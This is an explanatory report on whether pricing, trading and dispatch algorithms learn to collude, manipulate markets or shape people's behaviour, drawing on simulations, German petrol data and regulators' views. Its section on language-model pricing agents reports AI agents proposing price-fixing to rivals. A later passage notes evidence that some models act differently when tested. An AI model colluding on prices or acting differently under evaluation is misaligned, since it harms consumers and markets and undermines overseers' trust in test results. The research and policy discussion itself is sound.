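One criticism is that firms might not use such algorithms at all. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) treat the choice of algorithm as a game. According to Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), they argue that a rational firm whose rival used Q-learning would switch to something else if it could earn more by exploiting the rival's algorithm during training. Calvano and colleagues show that there is little to exploit after training. In about half of their sessions, each algorithm's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's, and in the rest, the losses from not playing the best reply were small. But they leave open how vulnerable the algorithms are during training, the period den Boer and colleagues worry about. Den Boer and colleagues also found that Q-learning can be a stable choice if a firm is patient or the algorithms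 learn quickly.

The result also depends on the algorithm's design. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes gave pricing algorithms enough economic knowledge to estimate what every other price would have earned and update all those estimates at once. These algorithms learned much faster and typically settled on competitive prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that algorithms which update one price at a time and explore at random do learn genuine collusion. Both findings can be true, in which case whether algorithms collude depends on a technical choice that a firm's engineers might make for unrelated reasons.

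Another objection is that prices can reach the level a cartel would choose without firms punishing each other for price cuts. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, model two firms that care only about current profit. Each firm considers two theories, one in which its rival's price is fixed and one in which the rival's price moves with the firm's own. The firm keeps updating both theories and how much it trusts each.

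An example with invented numbers shows how this raises prices. Each firm has no costs and sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. The competitive price is 4, and a cartel would charge 6. If a firm believes that its rival copies every price change exactly, it expects to sell 12 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and its expected profit is highest at 6. So a short-sighted firm with that belief chooses the cartel price on its own.

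The belief can arise by accident. Random shocks occasionally push both prices up together, so in each firm's data the other appears to be following it. Both then raise their prices, which makes the belief fit the data even better. At the cartel price, the two prices stop rising and no longer move together, and separate shocks pull them back towards 4. From outside, the decline looks like a price war to punish cheating. However, neither firm passes the sacrifice test, because by its own estimate neither ever gives up current profit.

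*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which simple rules that set a price as a function of rivals' prices can raise prices even when firms compete. Given these models, even a well-measured price rise after firms adopt algorithms isn't enough to show that the algorithms learned to collude.

### German petrol stations

The main evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024). German petrol stations have had to report price changes in real time since 2013, which gave the study a detailed record of prices at every station in the country. Trade publications suggested that pricing software with learning algorithms became widely available there in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it.

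The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the study's authors, they looked at four measures:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly its prices responded to changes in the price of crude oil
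- how strongly they responded to local weather

For each measure, a statistical test identified the week with the sharpest break. A station counted as an adopter if at least two measures had breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market. This timing makes the method more credible, but a station that began changing its prices more often for another reason could still count as an adopter.

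Comparing adopters with other stations would also be misleading, because a good manager might both adopt the software early and earn higher margins. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) therefore used an instrument, a factor that affects adoption but should not otherwise affect a station's margins. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. If most of a brand's stations adopt at once, headquarters has probably subsidised or supported the software, and that decision shouldn't depend on any one station's manager. The instrument would fail if headquarters changed its general pricing policy at the same time. As a check, the researchers used the quality of local broadband instead, since the software mostly runs online, and found similar but somewhat larger effects.

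Adopting pricing software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. This pattern is the strongest part of the evidence, because software that only predicted demand better should also help stations that have no competitors or whose rivals still set prices by hand. In the 2021 draft, adopters without local competitors had no significant change in average margins, and their highest prices fell.

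The estimated effect changed between versions of the study. The often-cited figures of 9% and 28% come from a 2020 working paper listed under Assad's name. A draft from July of that year, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), gives slightly higher figures. The published article's abstract gives no percentages, but Clark and Ershov report the estimates from the accepted version.

| Version | Rise in margins for adopters | Rise where every station in a small market adopted |
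|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2020 | 9% | 28% |
| Draft, July 2020 | 12% | Nearly 30% |
| Draft, January 2021 | 9% | 38% |
| Clark and Ershov's summary, 2023 | About 15% | Almost 40% |

The first column is lower because it includes adopters whose rivals had not adopted. Part of the growth in the second column comes from a smaller baseline. Between the July 2020 and January 2021 drafts, the rise fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.2 cents per litre, but the percentages imply that the usual margin fell from about 11 cents to about 8. The researchers changed the measures they used to identify adopters, but the effect kept the same direction and still depended on competitors adopting too.

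### Did the petrol software learn to collude?

In the 2021 draft, margins didn't start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. This delay suggests learning, because margins should have changed soon after installation if the software had been better at reading demand or bad at competing. Collusion, by contrast, builds up gradually in Calvano and colleagues' simulation.

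Other things could take a year too. Managers might gradually come to trust the software and override it less. They might also change its settings. According to the July 2020 draft, owners of one product could set a minimum price or goals such as keeping their market share. The vendor might release a better version. People can also be slow to learn to collude. Frick notes that an earlier study of petrol stations, by Byrne and de Roos, found that human sellers took about as long. The delay is evidence against better prediction as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether the software learned a strategy or people made decisions along the way that changed its behaviour.

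The stations' responses to each other are more specific evidence. Where both stations in a two-station market had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern, but so would a simple price-matching rule, and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015. To show collusion by Dorner's distinction, the researchers would need evidence that stations cut their prices further than was profitable in the short term.

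Shared software is another possible explanation. The July 2020 draft describes Pricecast Fuel, a product from the Danish company a2i Systems that, according to a trade magazine, was offered to several German petrol brands. Harrington (2024) describes the company's software as widely adopted in Germany. If two neighbouring stations use the same program, it could coordinate their prices by combining their data or by reacting to the same conditions in the same way. Neither station's algorithm would have to learn anything about the other. Clark and Ershov can't rule this out because the data don't show which program a station used. They recommend that competition authorities carry out a census. Dorner considers shared software a more immediate problem than algorithms that learn to collude by themselves. The researchers stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by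 any of the software companies or petrol brands.

### A century of practice

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning algorithms need far more time to settle than the petrol stations had. They take roughly a million simulated periods, and each period has to be long enough for customers to react to a new price. German stations changed their prices about once an hour on average, and at one period per hour, a million periods take about 114 years. Margins in Germany began to rise after about one year, or 8,760 periods.

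This gap may be smaller than it looks, because the simulated algorithms start to raise their profits long before their strategies stop changing. Companies can also train software before they install it. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what an algorithm had learned was specific to its old rival. But the new pairs settled on stable strategies in less than a tenth of the original time. If prices changed hourly, that could still take a decade. Learning time would be a much smaller obstacle in financial markets, where millions of interactions can take place within days.

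Frick tested whether a more modern method learns faster than Q-learning. Q-learning updates one table entry at a time, so learning about a price of 1.60 doesn't improve its estimate for 1.61. Frick's algorithms, called soft actor-critics, use one neural network to estimate how profitable each price will be and another to choose the price. Each observation also improves the estimates for similar prices, and the algorithms can explore more where their estimates are less certain. In the same simulated market, they reached prices above the competitive level within 50,000 periods, or a little under six years if prices are set hourly.

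The faster algorithms colluded less, and less reliably. Over 100 runs, the average profit gain was about 0.30, compared with about 0.40 for prices chosen at random. Frick forced each algorithm in turn to undercut its rival, as Calvano and colleagues had done, and the cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases. In those cases, the rival punished the cut and prices then gradually recovered, so high prices were each algorithm's best response to the other.

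The 36% share indicates collusion only if prices are also high, because a seller that already charges a competitive price has little to gain from undercutting. The share was higher, at 41%, after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. However, most of the profitable price cuts gained very little, typically hundredths of a percent or less, so a real firm might never notice the opportunity.

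Frick also mentions that another common method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. That is closer to the German timescale than any of the simulated collusion. The algorithm charged high prices whatever its rival did, so it never punished undercutting. This would be fragile, since any competitor could profit by charging less, but it again shows that the fastest way to reach high prices may not involve a strategy at all.

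We also don't know whether the German software learned by trial and error, as the algorithms in these simulations do. Its developers publish little about how it works, and Frick treats the question as open.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

In the clearest account of an algorithm raising prices by anticipating competitors, people designed the strategy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that Amazon used a secret pricing system, Project Nessie, to predict which products other online shops would reprice to match Amazon. Amazon allegedly raised its prices for those products and kept them high once the other shops had followed. The FTC says that this brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit, and that Amazon switched the system off during busy shopping periods when it expected more public attention, then back on afterwards.

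Amazon disputes this account. It says Nessie was meant to stop automatic price matching from making prices unsustainably low. According to the company, Nessie ran on a limited set of products for a few years and was dropped because it didn't work as intended.

If the FTC is right, Nessie took account of rivals' reactions and changed the market in Amazon's favour. It may have risked some sales before competitors followed. But the plan came from Amazon's staff, and the algorithm supplied the predictions. Nessie also didn't require algorithms to collude, because the other shops only had to use ordinary price-matching software. An outsider who saw only the prices would have found it very hard to distinguish the staff's plan from a strategy an algorithm learned. The FTC could describe the plan because it had access to Amazon's internal records.

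### Pricing agents built on language models

Since 2024, researchers have also tested pricing agents that prompt a large language model. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4-based agents into a market much like Calvano and colleagues'. In each period, each agent read recent prices and profits and its own earlier notes, then chose a new price. The agents settled above the competitive price within a few hundred periods, which would be less than two weeks if prices changed hourly.

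Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on their prices. The researchers told all the agents to maximise long-run profit, but reminded some that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Those agents charged less than the others, though still more than the competitive price. The agents that charged more also mentioned avoiding a price war more often in their written plans.

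These agents can reach high prices quickly because the language model has already learned about markets, price wars and competitors from its training text. They don't have to discover punishment by trial and error, so they don't need the century of practice. This makes them different from a system that acquires a strategy over years of retraining on its own results.

Agents that can send messages can collude explicitly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported in February 2026 on a simulation in which several agents ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors, and they agreed. Each agent had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, with no mention of price-fixing. Competition law generally targets explicit agreements of this kind, and the emails would be evidence of one.

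The tacit version would be easier to miss. A shop that tried several prompts and kept the most profitable one could easily end up with wording that discourages price cuts, even if nobody there had thought about collusion. The outer loop in the news-feed simulations makes the same kind of selection, but among trained networks instead of prompts. If the shop's competitors also compared prompts by profit, each would have a reason to keep similar wording.

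## Could trading systems learn to manipulate markets?

Trading systems have already learned to manipulate markets in simulations. Simple trading algorithms have learned to hold back from competing with each other, and more advanced ones have learned to inflate price bubbles together and sell to investors who buy in later. Nobody appears to have traced a real market incident to such a strategy, and most trading firms don't seem to use systems that could learn one.

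Speculators collude by trading less, as an example with invented numbers shows. An asset usually worth $100 will turn out to be worth $112, and only two speculators know it. Each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If each maximises its own profit, both buy 4 units, the price rises to $108, and each earns 4 × $4 = $16. If both bought only 3, the price would stop at $106 and each would earn $18, which is the most they could each earn by colluding equally and only 12.5% more than by competing. But either one could then buy a fourth unit and earn $20, leaving the other with $15.

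### Two learning traders in a simulated market

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) puts learning algorithms into a market of this kind. A new short-lived asset trades in each period, and two speculators know its true value. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. "Information-insensitive" investors ignore the news. They buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders but can't tell them apart. It sets the price to limit both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

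Each speculator uses Q-learning, as the sellers did in Calvano and colleagues' simulation. Its only inputs are the asset's current value and the last period's value and price. With 10 possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, its table has 46,500 entries. The two speculators can't see each other's orders or exchange messages. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and measured profits on Calvano and colleagues' scale, where 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

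### Collusion through price triggers

With little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, the traders scored about 0.75. They earned only about 10% more than they would have by competing, but that was most of the extra profit a cartel could have made.

Dou and colleagues tested what kept profits high by forcing one trader to place a larger order than usual for a single period. That trader earned more, at its rival's expense. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. This is the pattern of reward and punishment that sustains collusion between sellers, except that these traders have to infer cheating from the price.

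In another test, the researchers moved the price with unexpected noise orders. A tiny shock produced no reaction on average, while three larger shocks of very different sizes produced similar bursts of aggressive trading. The traders had learned a price-trigger strategy, in which they trade cautiously until the price moves past a threshold, regardless of who moved it, and then trade aggressively. When the researchers removed the last period's price from the traders' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

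The algorithms learn this strategy in stages. Early on, both choose orders at random, and large orders do better on average. Both therefore start placing large orders, which move the price a long way and leave little profit. Each algorithm then learns that a large order placed after a calm period leads to this unprofitable state, and the order's estimated value falls below that of a small one. Both switch to small orders after calm periods but still place large ones after a big price move.

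Each algorithm's estimates include the effects of its rival's response, and it gives up profit now to avoid those effects, without identifying them as punishment. By keeping the price steady, it also keeps its rival's orders small. The behaviour therefore passes all three tests for a strategic capability.

### Collusion through bad luck

The researchers then made the typical noise order 1,000 times larger. Prices now revealed too little about the other speculator's orders for punishment to work, but profits stayed well above the competitive level.

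The reason is a bias in how the algorithms learn. In the earlier example, a trader whose rival buys 4 units earns $16 by buying 4 and $15 by buying 3. Noise traders who happen to buy at the same time push up the price and can turn the profit into a loss, which is bigger on a bigger order. A few bad periods might lower the trader's estimate for buying 4 units to $13. It then switches to 3 and stops trying 4, so it never learns that 4 is better. A few lucky periods might raise the estimate to $19, but the trader would then keep buying 4, and later results would correct the error.

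If both traders give up on large orders in this way, each buys 3 units and earns $18. Dou and colleagues call the bias "over-pruning" because the algorithm discards good options too early. They call the result "artificial stupidity", in contrast to price triggers, which they call "artificial intelligence".

| | Price triggers | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors | Much noise trading, or few information-insensitive investors |
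| Response to a rival's larger order | Both trade aggressively in the next period | None |
| Effect of more noise trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of valuing later profits more | More collusion | Almost none |
| Strategic capability | Yes | No |

Over-pruning fails the reaction and sacrifice tests, because the traders don't respond to each other and never give up any profit according to their own estimates, which are mistaken. The difference can't be detected from profits alone, since each trader earned an average of about 54 in both markets, in the simulation's units. With little noise, nearly all of this came from the information-insensitive investors. With more noise, those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

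Both routes also harm the wider market. Prices reflect less of what the speculators know, and other investors find it harder to trade without moving the price.

A firm could break the second kind of collusion by using a better algorithm. In the noisy market, an algorithm learned more accurately when it gave less weight to each new result, and a firm had a strong incentive to use such an algorithm if its rival's learned crudely. If both algorithms learned very accurately, both firms earned much less. Dou and colleagues also let the algorithms choose their own learning rates, and found that both could settle on crude learning. But at a real firm, engineers would normally choose the learning rate and would have good reason to try a better one.

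### Algorithms that create bubbles

The first study's trading algorithms learn only from past results. The same researchers' second study, which Dou (2026) presented as *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, adds a planning module that predicts how the algorithms' actions will change the market they face later.

The simulated market has a few informed speculators and a group of positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. It also has arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing, but only up to a limit.

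Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $110. The speculators buy together at an average price of $108 and keep buying until the price passes $110. Positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price is rising, then push it to $125. The speculators sell at an average of $118 as the price falls back to $110. They make $10 a unit, mostly at the expense of the investors who followed them. These numbers are invented, but *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the same sequence in the simulations. The planning algorithms amplified a real rise in value and then closed their positions together, while the simpler algorithms did not.

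This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion for two reasons. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to sell at $125 before the others do, so the plan may collapse just before it becomes profitable. And if one speculator spoils the plan early, no large bubble forms, so the others have little means of punishing that speculator. Dou reports that the algorithms overcame both problems with a more complex form of price trigger, without communicating. When positive-feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles, or the equivalent in falling prices, and made the market much less stable.

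This is probably the clearest learned strategy in any of the trading simulations. The speculators push the price away from the asset's value because of how other investors will react, and later profit from that reaction. But the researchers built the people who could be influenced into the simulation, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated news feed. Positive-feedback investors chase price rises by definition, but real investors who kept losing money this way might stop or run out of funds.

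### Misleading orders

Spoofing is placing orders to mislead other traders and then cancelling them. Traders treat the orders waiting on an exchange as evidence of what others want to buy or sell, so an order can change the price without being filled. An algorithm that learns only from profit is not trained to prefer an honest order to an equally profitable misleading one.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, modelled a market maker that learns which orders to place. The algorithm learned to manipulate other traders' view of supply and demand, and did so more often when it was more willing to risk holding a large position. Spoofing was the special case in which the market maker preferred that its misleading orders not trade. Using Nasdaq data, the researchers found that real market conditions would allow an algorithm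 to learn this behaviour. Two learning market makers could also learn to coordinate their manipulation.

*Can an AI perform market manipulation at its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) studied price manipulation more generally, using a genetic algorithm, which tests many strategies, keeps the most profitable and makes new variants of them. In a simulated market, the algorithm found that manipulating the price was the most profitable strategy, although its builder hadn't asked for manipulation. The selection works much like the outer loop in the news-feed simulations, and a trading firm that kept whichever strategies made the most money could select for manipulation in the same way.

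### From the laboratory to the market

Goldstein argues that such simulations are good evidence about real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, has no awareness of being in a laboratory. That is true of the algorithm, but a real market may be very different from the simulated one, with more competitors, changing conditions and firms that replace their software. Dou and colleagues are more cautious in the first study, describing it as a qualitative proof of concept and noting that real trading systems may not rely on Q-learning.

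Goldstein's point may not hold for traders built on large language models either. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use (Breeden, 2026).

Learning time is another obstacle. The traders in the first study needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods for their strategies to settle. At one period per millisecond and 6.5 hours of trading a day, that would take from less than a day to more than eight years. But each period in the model ends when the asset expires and its true value becomes known. If that happened once per trading day, even 20 million periods would take about 79,000 years. Firms could train their systems in a simulator first, but as with pricing algorithms, much of what the systems learned might not carry over to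 new rivals.

### What trading firms use

The Bank of England found in April 2025 that firms trading by algorithm in busy markets widely used established techniques such as decision trees, which make predictions by applying a series of simple tests to the data. The firms used these techniques mainly to improve the predictions behind their trading strategies. The Bank also cited an International Monetary Fund finding that over half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI. That shows strong interest, but firms don't necessarily use the inventions they patent.

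A predictor trained only on past prices is unlikely to learn any of the strategies above. Those prices are already fixed, so they don't show whether a larger order would have provoked a rival or attracted other buyers. To learn that, the predictor would need to train in a simulator that models those reactions, or on the results of its own live trades.

Firms are experimenting with neural networks that trade with little human involvement, but the Bank identified several obstacles. These systems need much more high-quality data than a price predictor does, and many markets don't have enough. They can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions, and a risk manager may not understand why they hold a position. A firm that let one trade freely could lose a great deal of money, so it has reason to be cautious even if it doesn't care about market stability.

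Some reinforcement learning has reached real markets. Dou and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it. But an order type is a service that exchanges offer traders, so its approval doesn't show that speculators use similar methods to seek profits.

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK markets, also survey financial firms. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports 118 responses. Firms said that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but described only 2% as fully autonomous. These figures cover insurers, lenders and payment companies as well as investment firms, so they are weak evidence about trading. The next survey closed on 31 July 2026, with results expected by the end of the year, according to the law firm Burges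 Salmon in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). Participation is voluntary, so the results will depend on what firms choose to disclose.

### What worries the Bank of England

The Bank's warning about models that learn to make market stress more likely came from its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. In the same April 2025 report, the committee said that more autonomous models could also collude or manipulate markets in other ways without their human managers intending or knowing it.

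The committee's report also draws on a 2024 speech by Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee. Hall suggested that a market with widespread autonomous AI trading might absorb information faster than one run by human traders but cope less well with shocks. For example, if many systems held similar positions, a fall in prices could force them all to sell at once and drive prices down further.

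Ten funds using the same ordinary price predictor could cause this kind of crash without any learned strategy, if they all sold on the same signal without taking account of one another. Their selling could look coordinated and do more damage than successful collusion, so a crash involving AI traders would not in itself be evidence that they had learned to cause one.

*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee dated 1 April 2026, said that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole financial system. The letter warned that the risk could grow quickly because firms intended to use advanced AI more. The Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

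In her June speech, she said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She cited a Financial Markets Standards Board review that gives practitioners' views, so the evidence comes largely from the industry itself. She also said that agents' objectives could drift from their original goals, and suggested considering a market-wide "kill switch" to halt trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some industry and academic members worried that such switches could unintentionally disrupt essential functions such as payments. Some also asked whether AI-driven trading posed any new risks compared with ordinary algorithmic trading.

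The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, gave a similar account of current use, adding coding support and surveillance to the list of tasks. The Bank said firms might rely on AI more directly for trading decisions if it began to outperform traditional models in tests. To prepare, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, are working on Project Logos, in which they will observe language-model agents managing portfolios in a simulated market.

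Much of this recent work concerns language-model agents, but the traders in Dou and colleagues' first study were far simpler programs whose tables could fit on an ordinary laptop. A firm could therefore truthfully report that it doesn't use advanced AI for trading while running a learning algorithm capable of the same kind of collusion.

### Why a real case would be hard to recognise

According to Dou and colleagues, Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. This is the closest thing to a report of learned cooperation in a live market, but Dou and colleagues don't identify a firm, a market or an incident. The Bank's assessments discuss learned manipulation as a future possibility and don't describe a case either.

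This lack of cases is only weak evidence that learned manipulation hasn't happened, because researchers can't easily look for it. Goldstein says no data are available on which market participants use which algorithms. In the German petrol study, researchers could follow each station's prices and infer when it had adopted new software. But a trading firm may run many strategies at once, so changes in its overall trading could come from any of them.

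Even complete records of orders and prices might not show whether speculators colluded. In the earlier example, two colluding speculators who know that an asset is worth $112 each buy 3 units, and the price rises to $106. Two competing speculators who believe it is worth $109 would also buy 3 units each and produce the same price. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would have to know what the speculators believed when they traded. Learning the asset's true value later would not be enough, since they might have misjudged it.

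A firm's forecasts and models could supply some of the missing evidence, but firms keep both secret because their profits depend on them. Firms also tend to build their models in-house, so no outside supplier can explain them. Investigators have traditionally looked for messages or other signs of intent, but two algorithms that learned to hold back would leave none. The strategy might appear only as numbers in a table or a neural network, alongside slightly higher profits that the firm's managers had no reason to question.

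## What do logistics and dispatch systems learn?

Dispatch and inventory systems accept a loss now for a larger return later because their designers built them to do so. They learn where a driver will be useful in an hour, or how much stock a warehouse will need next month. No published study shows that such a system has learned to change how drivers, workers or suppliers behave. Drivers' pay has worsened in at least one large market, Uber's in the UK, but the evidence suggests that this was mainly because of decisions made by people at the company.

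### Matching drivers to riders

Lyft's dispatch system counts a driver's likely later earnings as well as the fare. Azagirre and colleagues tested it in 2021 by switching it on and off in each region for a month. They couldn't split drivers into two groups because the new system would move drivers around the city and so affect both groups. Requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. The team avoided neural networks for estimating drivers' future earnings because it considered them too opaque for such a critical system.

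Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe a similar dispatcher at the Chinese company DiDi. It matches drivers and riders every two seconds and scores each possible pair roughly like this:

score = p × [ w₁ · fare + w₂ · (γV(s′) − V(s)) − w₃ · penalty ]

Here *p* is the chance that the ride goes ahead, *V* is the estimated value of having a driver in a given place, and the penalty covers drawbacks such as a long pickup. An automated search in a simulator chose the weights. For one city, the weight on the fare fell from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.008 at the end, while the weight on future value rose from 0.57 to 0.992. The researchers attribute this to the estimates of future value, which start out poor each day and improve as rides come in.

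In a two-week test in five cities, drivers' total income rose about 1.3%, but fell 0.7% in one of the smaller cities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that learning supplies only the long-run values in this system, while a conventional optimiser still makes the assignments.

DiDi has since used learned models for more of the decision. *EXHOLD* (2026) replaced hand-written rules for how long to hold back a possible match. *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) then replaced the handcrafted reward for that decision with guidance from a learned reward model, which DiDi tested in five Brazilian cities until late June. *GenMatch* (2026) generates the matches directly. In live tests it raised driver income by 3% and the rate at which drivers answered requests by 14%. Engineers made each of these changes deliberately, so they aren't capability creep in the strict sense, but they do move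 choices out of rules that people can read and into models.

### Ordering stock

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, describe a system at Amazon that decides how many units of each product to order. Its reward in each period is

reward = price × units sold − unit cost × units ordered

and training maximises the discounted total. An order costs money at once, but the goods usually arrive later, so a system that counted only the current week would order almost nothing. In a randomised test on 10,000 products over 26 weeks, the system held about 12% less inventory than Amazon's existing one, with no detectable change in revenue.

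The system trains on two years of records by calculating what it would have earned if it had ordered different amounts. This works only if demand, delivery times, prices and costs would have been the same whatever it ordered. Madeka and colleagues prove that this assumption makes learning much easier, because the same records can then be used to test any ordering policy.

The same assumption prevents the system from learning to influence suppliers. For example, a month of heavy orders might lead a real supplier to reserve capacity and deliver in one week instead of three. In the replay, deliveries would still take three weeks, and the heavy orders would just look like excess stock. The assumption isn't strictly true, and Madeka and colleagues mention that unit costs may depend on order size.

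The largest published deployment is Alibaba's. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that since October 2025 a single reinforcement learning model has ordered all the stock that Alibaba manages on its Tmall shopping site, covering over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. Staff decide how to weigh shortages against slow-moving stock, and the model's structure discourages mistakes such as placing a large order for a full warehouse. When Alibaba rolled the model out widely in April 2025, stock sat in warehouses for one to two days less than a simulation of the old system predicted, with no noticeable increase in shortages. The Chinese retailer JD.com has started on a smaller scale, with 331 products according to *ORPR* (2025).

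Each time Alibaba retrains its model, the records it uses may already reflect how suppliers responded to the previous version. As with other performative predictions, fitting those records doesn't reward the model for having caused the response. Choosing between versions by their live results could reward it, but this is slow in retail. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) explains that a change in Amazon's buying takes weeks to show up in revenue, because suppliers have to ship the goods and customers have to buy them. A retailer can therefore compare far fewer versions in a year than a social media company can.

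### Coordinating warehouse robots

Amazon has hundreds of thousands of mobile robots that carry shelves and packages. *DeepFleet* (2025) presents four neural networks, with 13 million to 900 million parameters, trained on millions of robot-hours of records to predict how such robots will move. The researchers compared each network's 60-second forecast with what the robots did. A 97-million-parameter network that uses only data on each robot's surroundings came within 3.4% of the true share of time that robots lost to congestion. The largest network, which treats the whole floor as an image, was off by 187%.

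These networks learn to copy recorded movements and receive no reward for moving goods faster. The 60 seconds is therefore how far ahead they forecast, which is different from how far ahead a system looks when it learns to increase its future rewards. The paper lists routing and rescheduling as applications Amazon hopes to build, but doesn't show the networks directing robots. It estimates that training a billion-parameter version would take about 10^22 FLOP, or a few weeks on a small cluster.

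If Amazon later trained such a network to raise output, it might learn to hold one robot back so that others could pass. The robots would just follow commands, but people at the picking stations might work differently if shelves arrived faster. A network trained on their output could learn from that change in how they work.

### How far do these systems meet the tests?

| System | Reaction | Sacrifice | Influence |
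|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft's and DiDi's dispatchers | Narrowly: they estimate who will cancel or refuse | Yes | They move drivers, as intended |
| Amazon's and Alibaba's ordering systems | No | Yes | Training doesn't reward it |
| DeepFleet | No | No | Training doesn't reward it |

The dispatch systems come closest to having a strategic capability. They account for how people respond to an offer, and they will pass over a better fare to put a driver in a better place. Putting drivers where riders need them also raises the systems' scores, so in a literal sense they pass the influence test too, but they were built to do this. A learned strategy would have to involve something nobody specified, such as making drivers accept worse rides or stay online longer.

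### Could a dispatcher train its drivers?

DiDi's formula could change drivers' habits without anyone planning it. Suppose two drivers wait in the same place, and the dispatcher scores a good ride at 20 and a poor one at 10 before multiplying by *p*, the probability that the driver accepts. The easy-going driver accepts either ride 90% of the time. The choosy driver accepts the good ride 90% of the time and the poor one 50%. Giving the choosy driver the poor ride produces a total score of 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 23, while giving it to the easy-going driver produces 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 27. The dispatcher therefore gives the easy-going driver the poor ride, and drivers who noticed the pattern would have a reason to refuse more often.

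DiDi's dispatcher also discards pairs whose chance of completion is too low, so a driver who refused very often might get no offers at all. Both effects require *p* to reflect each driver's own record. DiDi says that *p* depends on features of the driver and the ride, but the published results are citywide averages, which don't show whether either effect occurs.

A deliberate version would be hard for these systems to learn because their estimates of future earnings can't reflect that a particular driver has become more compliant over the past month. Lyft's estimate depends on place, time, vehicle type and local conditions, while DiDi's depends only on place.

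The way companies test dispatchers also weakens the outer loop. DiDi's two-week test switched between the old and new systems every three hours, and the ALIGN-HOLD test used half-hour slots. The same drivers work under both versions, so if the new one slowly made them more willing to accept poor rides, the old one would benefit too after the next switch, and the change wouldn't make the new version look better in the comparison. In the earlier news-app example, by contrast, each variant kept its own users and gained from having changed them. The drawback of switching is that the tests can't detect slow influence on drivers either.

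Drivers may also ignore a dispatcher's requests. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) simulates a ride-hailing platform with language models playing self-interested drivers. The simulated drivers turned down 11% to 29% of the platform's offers to pay them to reposition, depending on the setting, and often moved on their own initiative. These percentages mean little for a real city because the drivers were language models.

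### What happened to Uber drivers' pay?

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied 258 UK Uber drivers who used their data-protection rights to obtain their records from the company. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed commission, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

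| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's cut of the fare, mean | 25% | About 25% |
| Uber's cut of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
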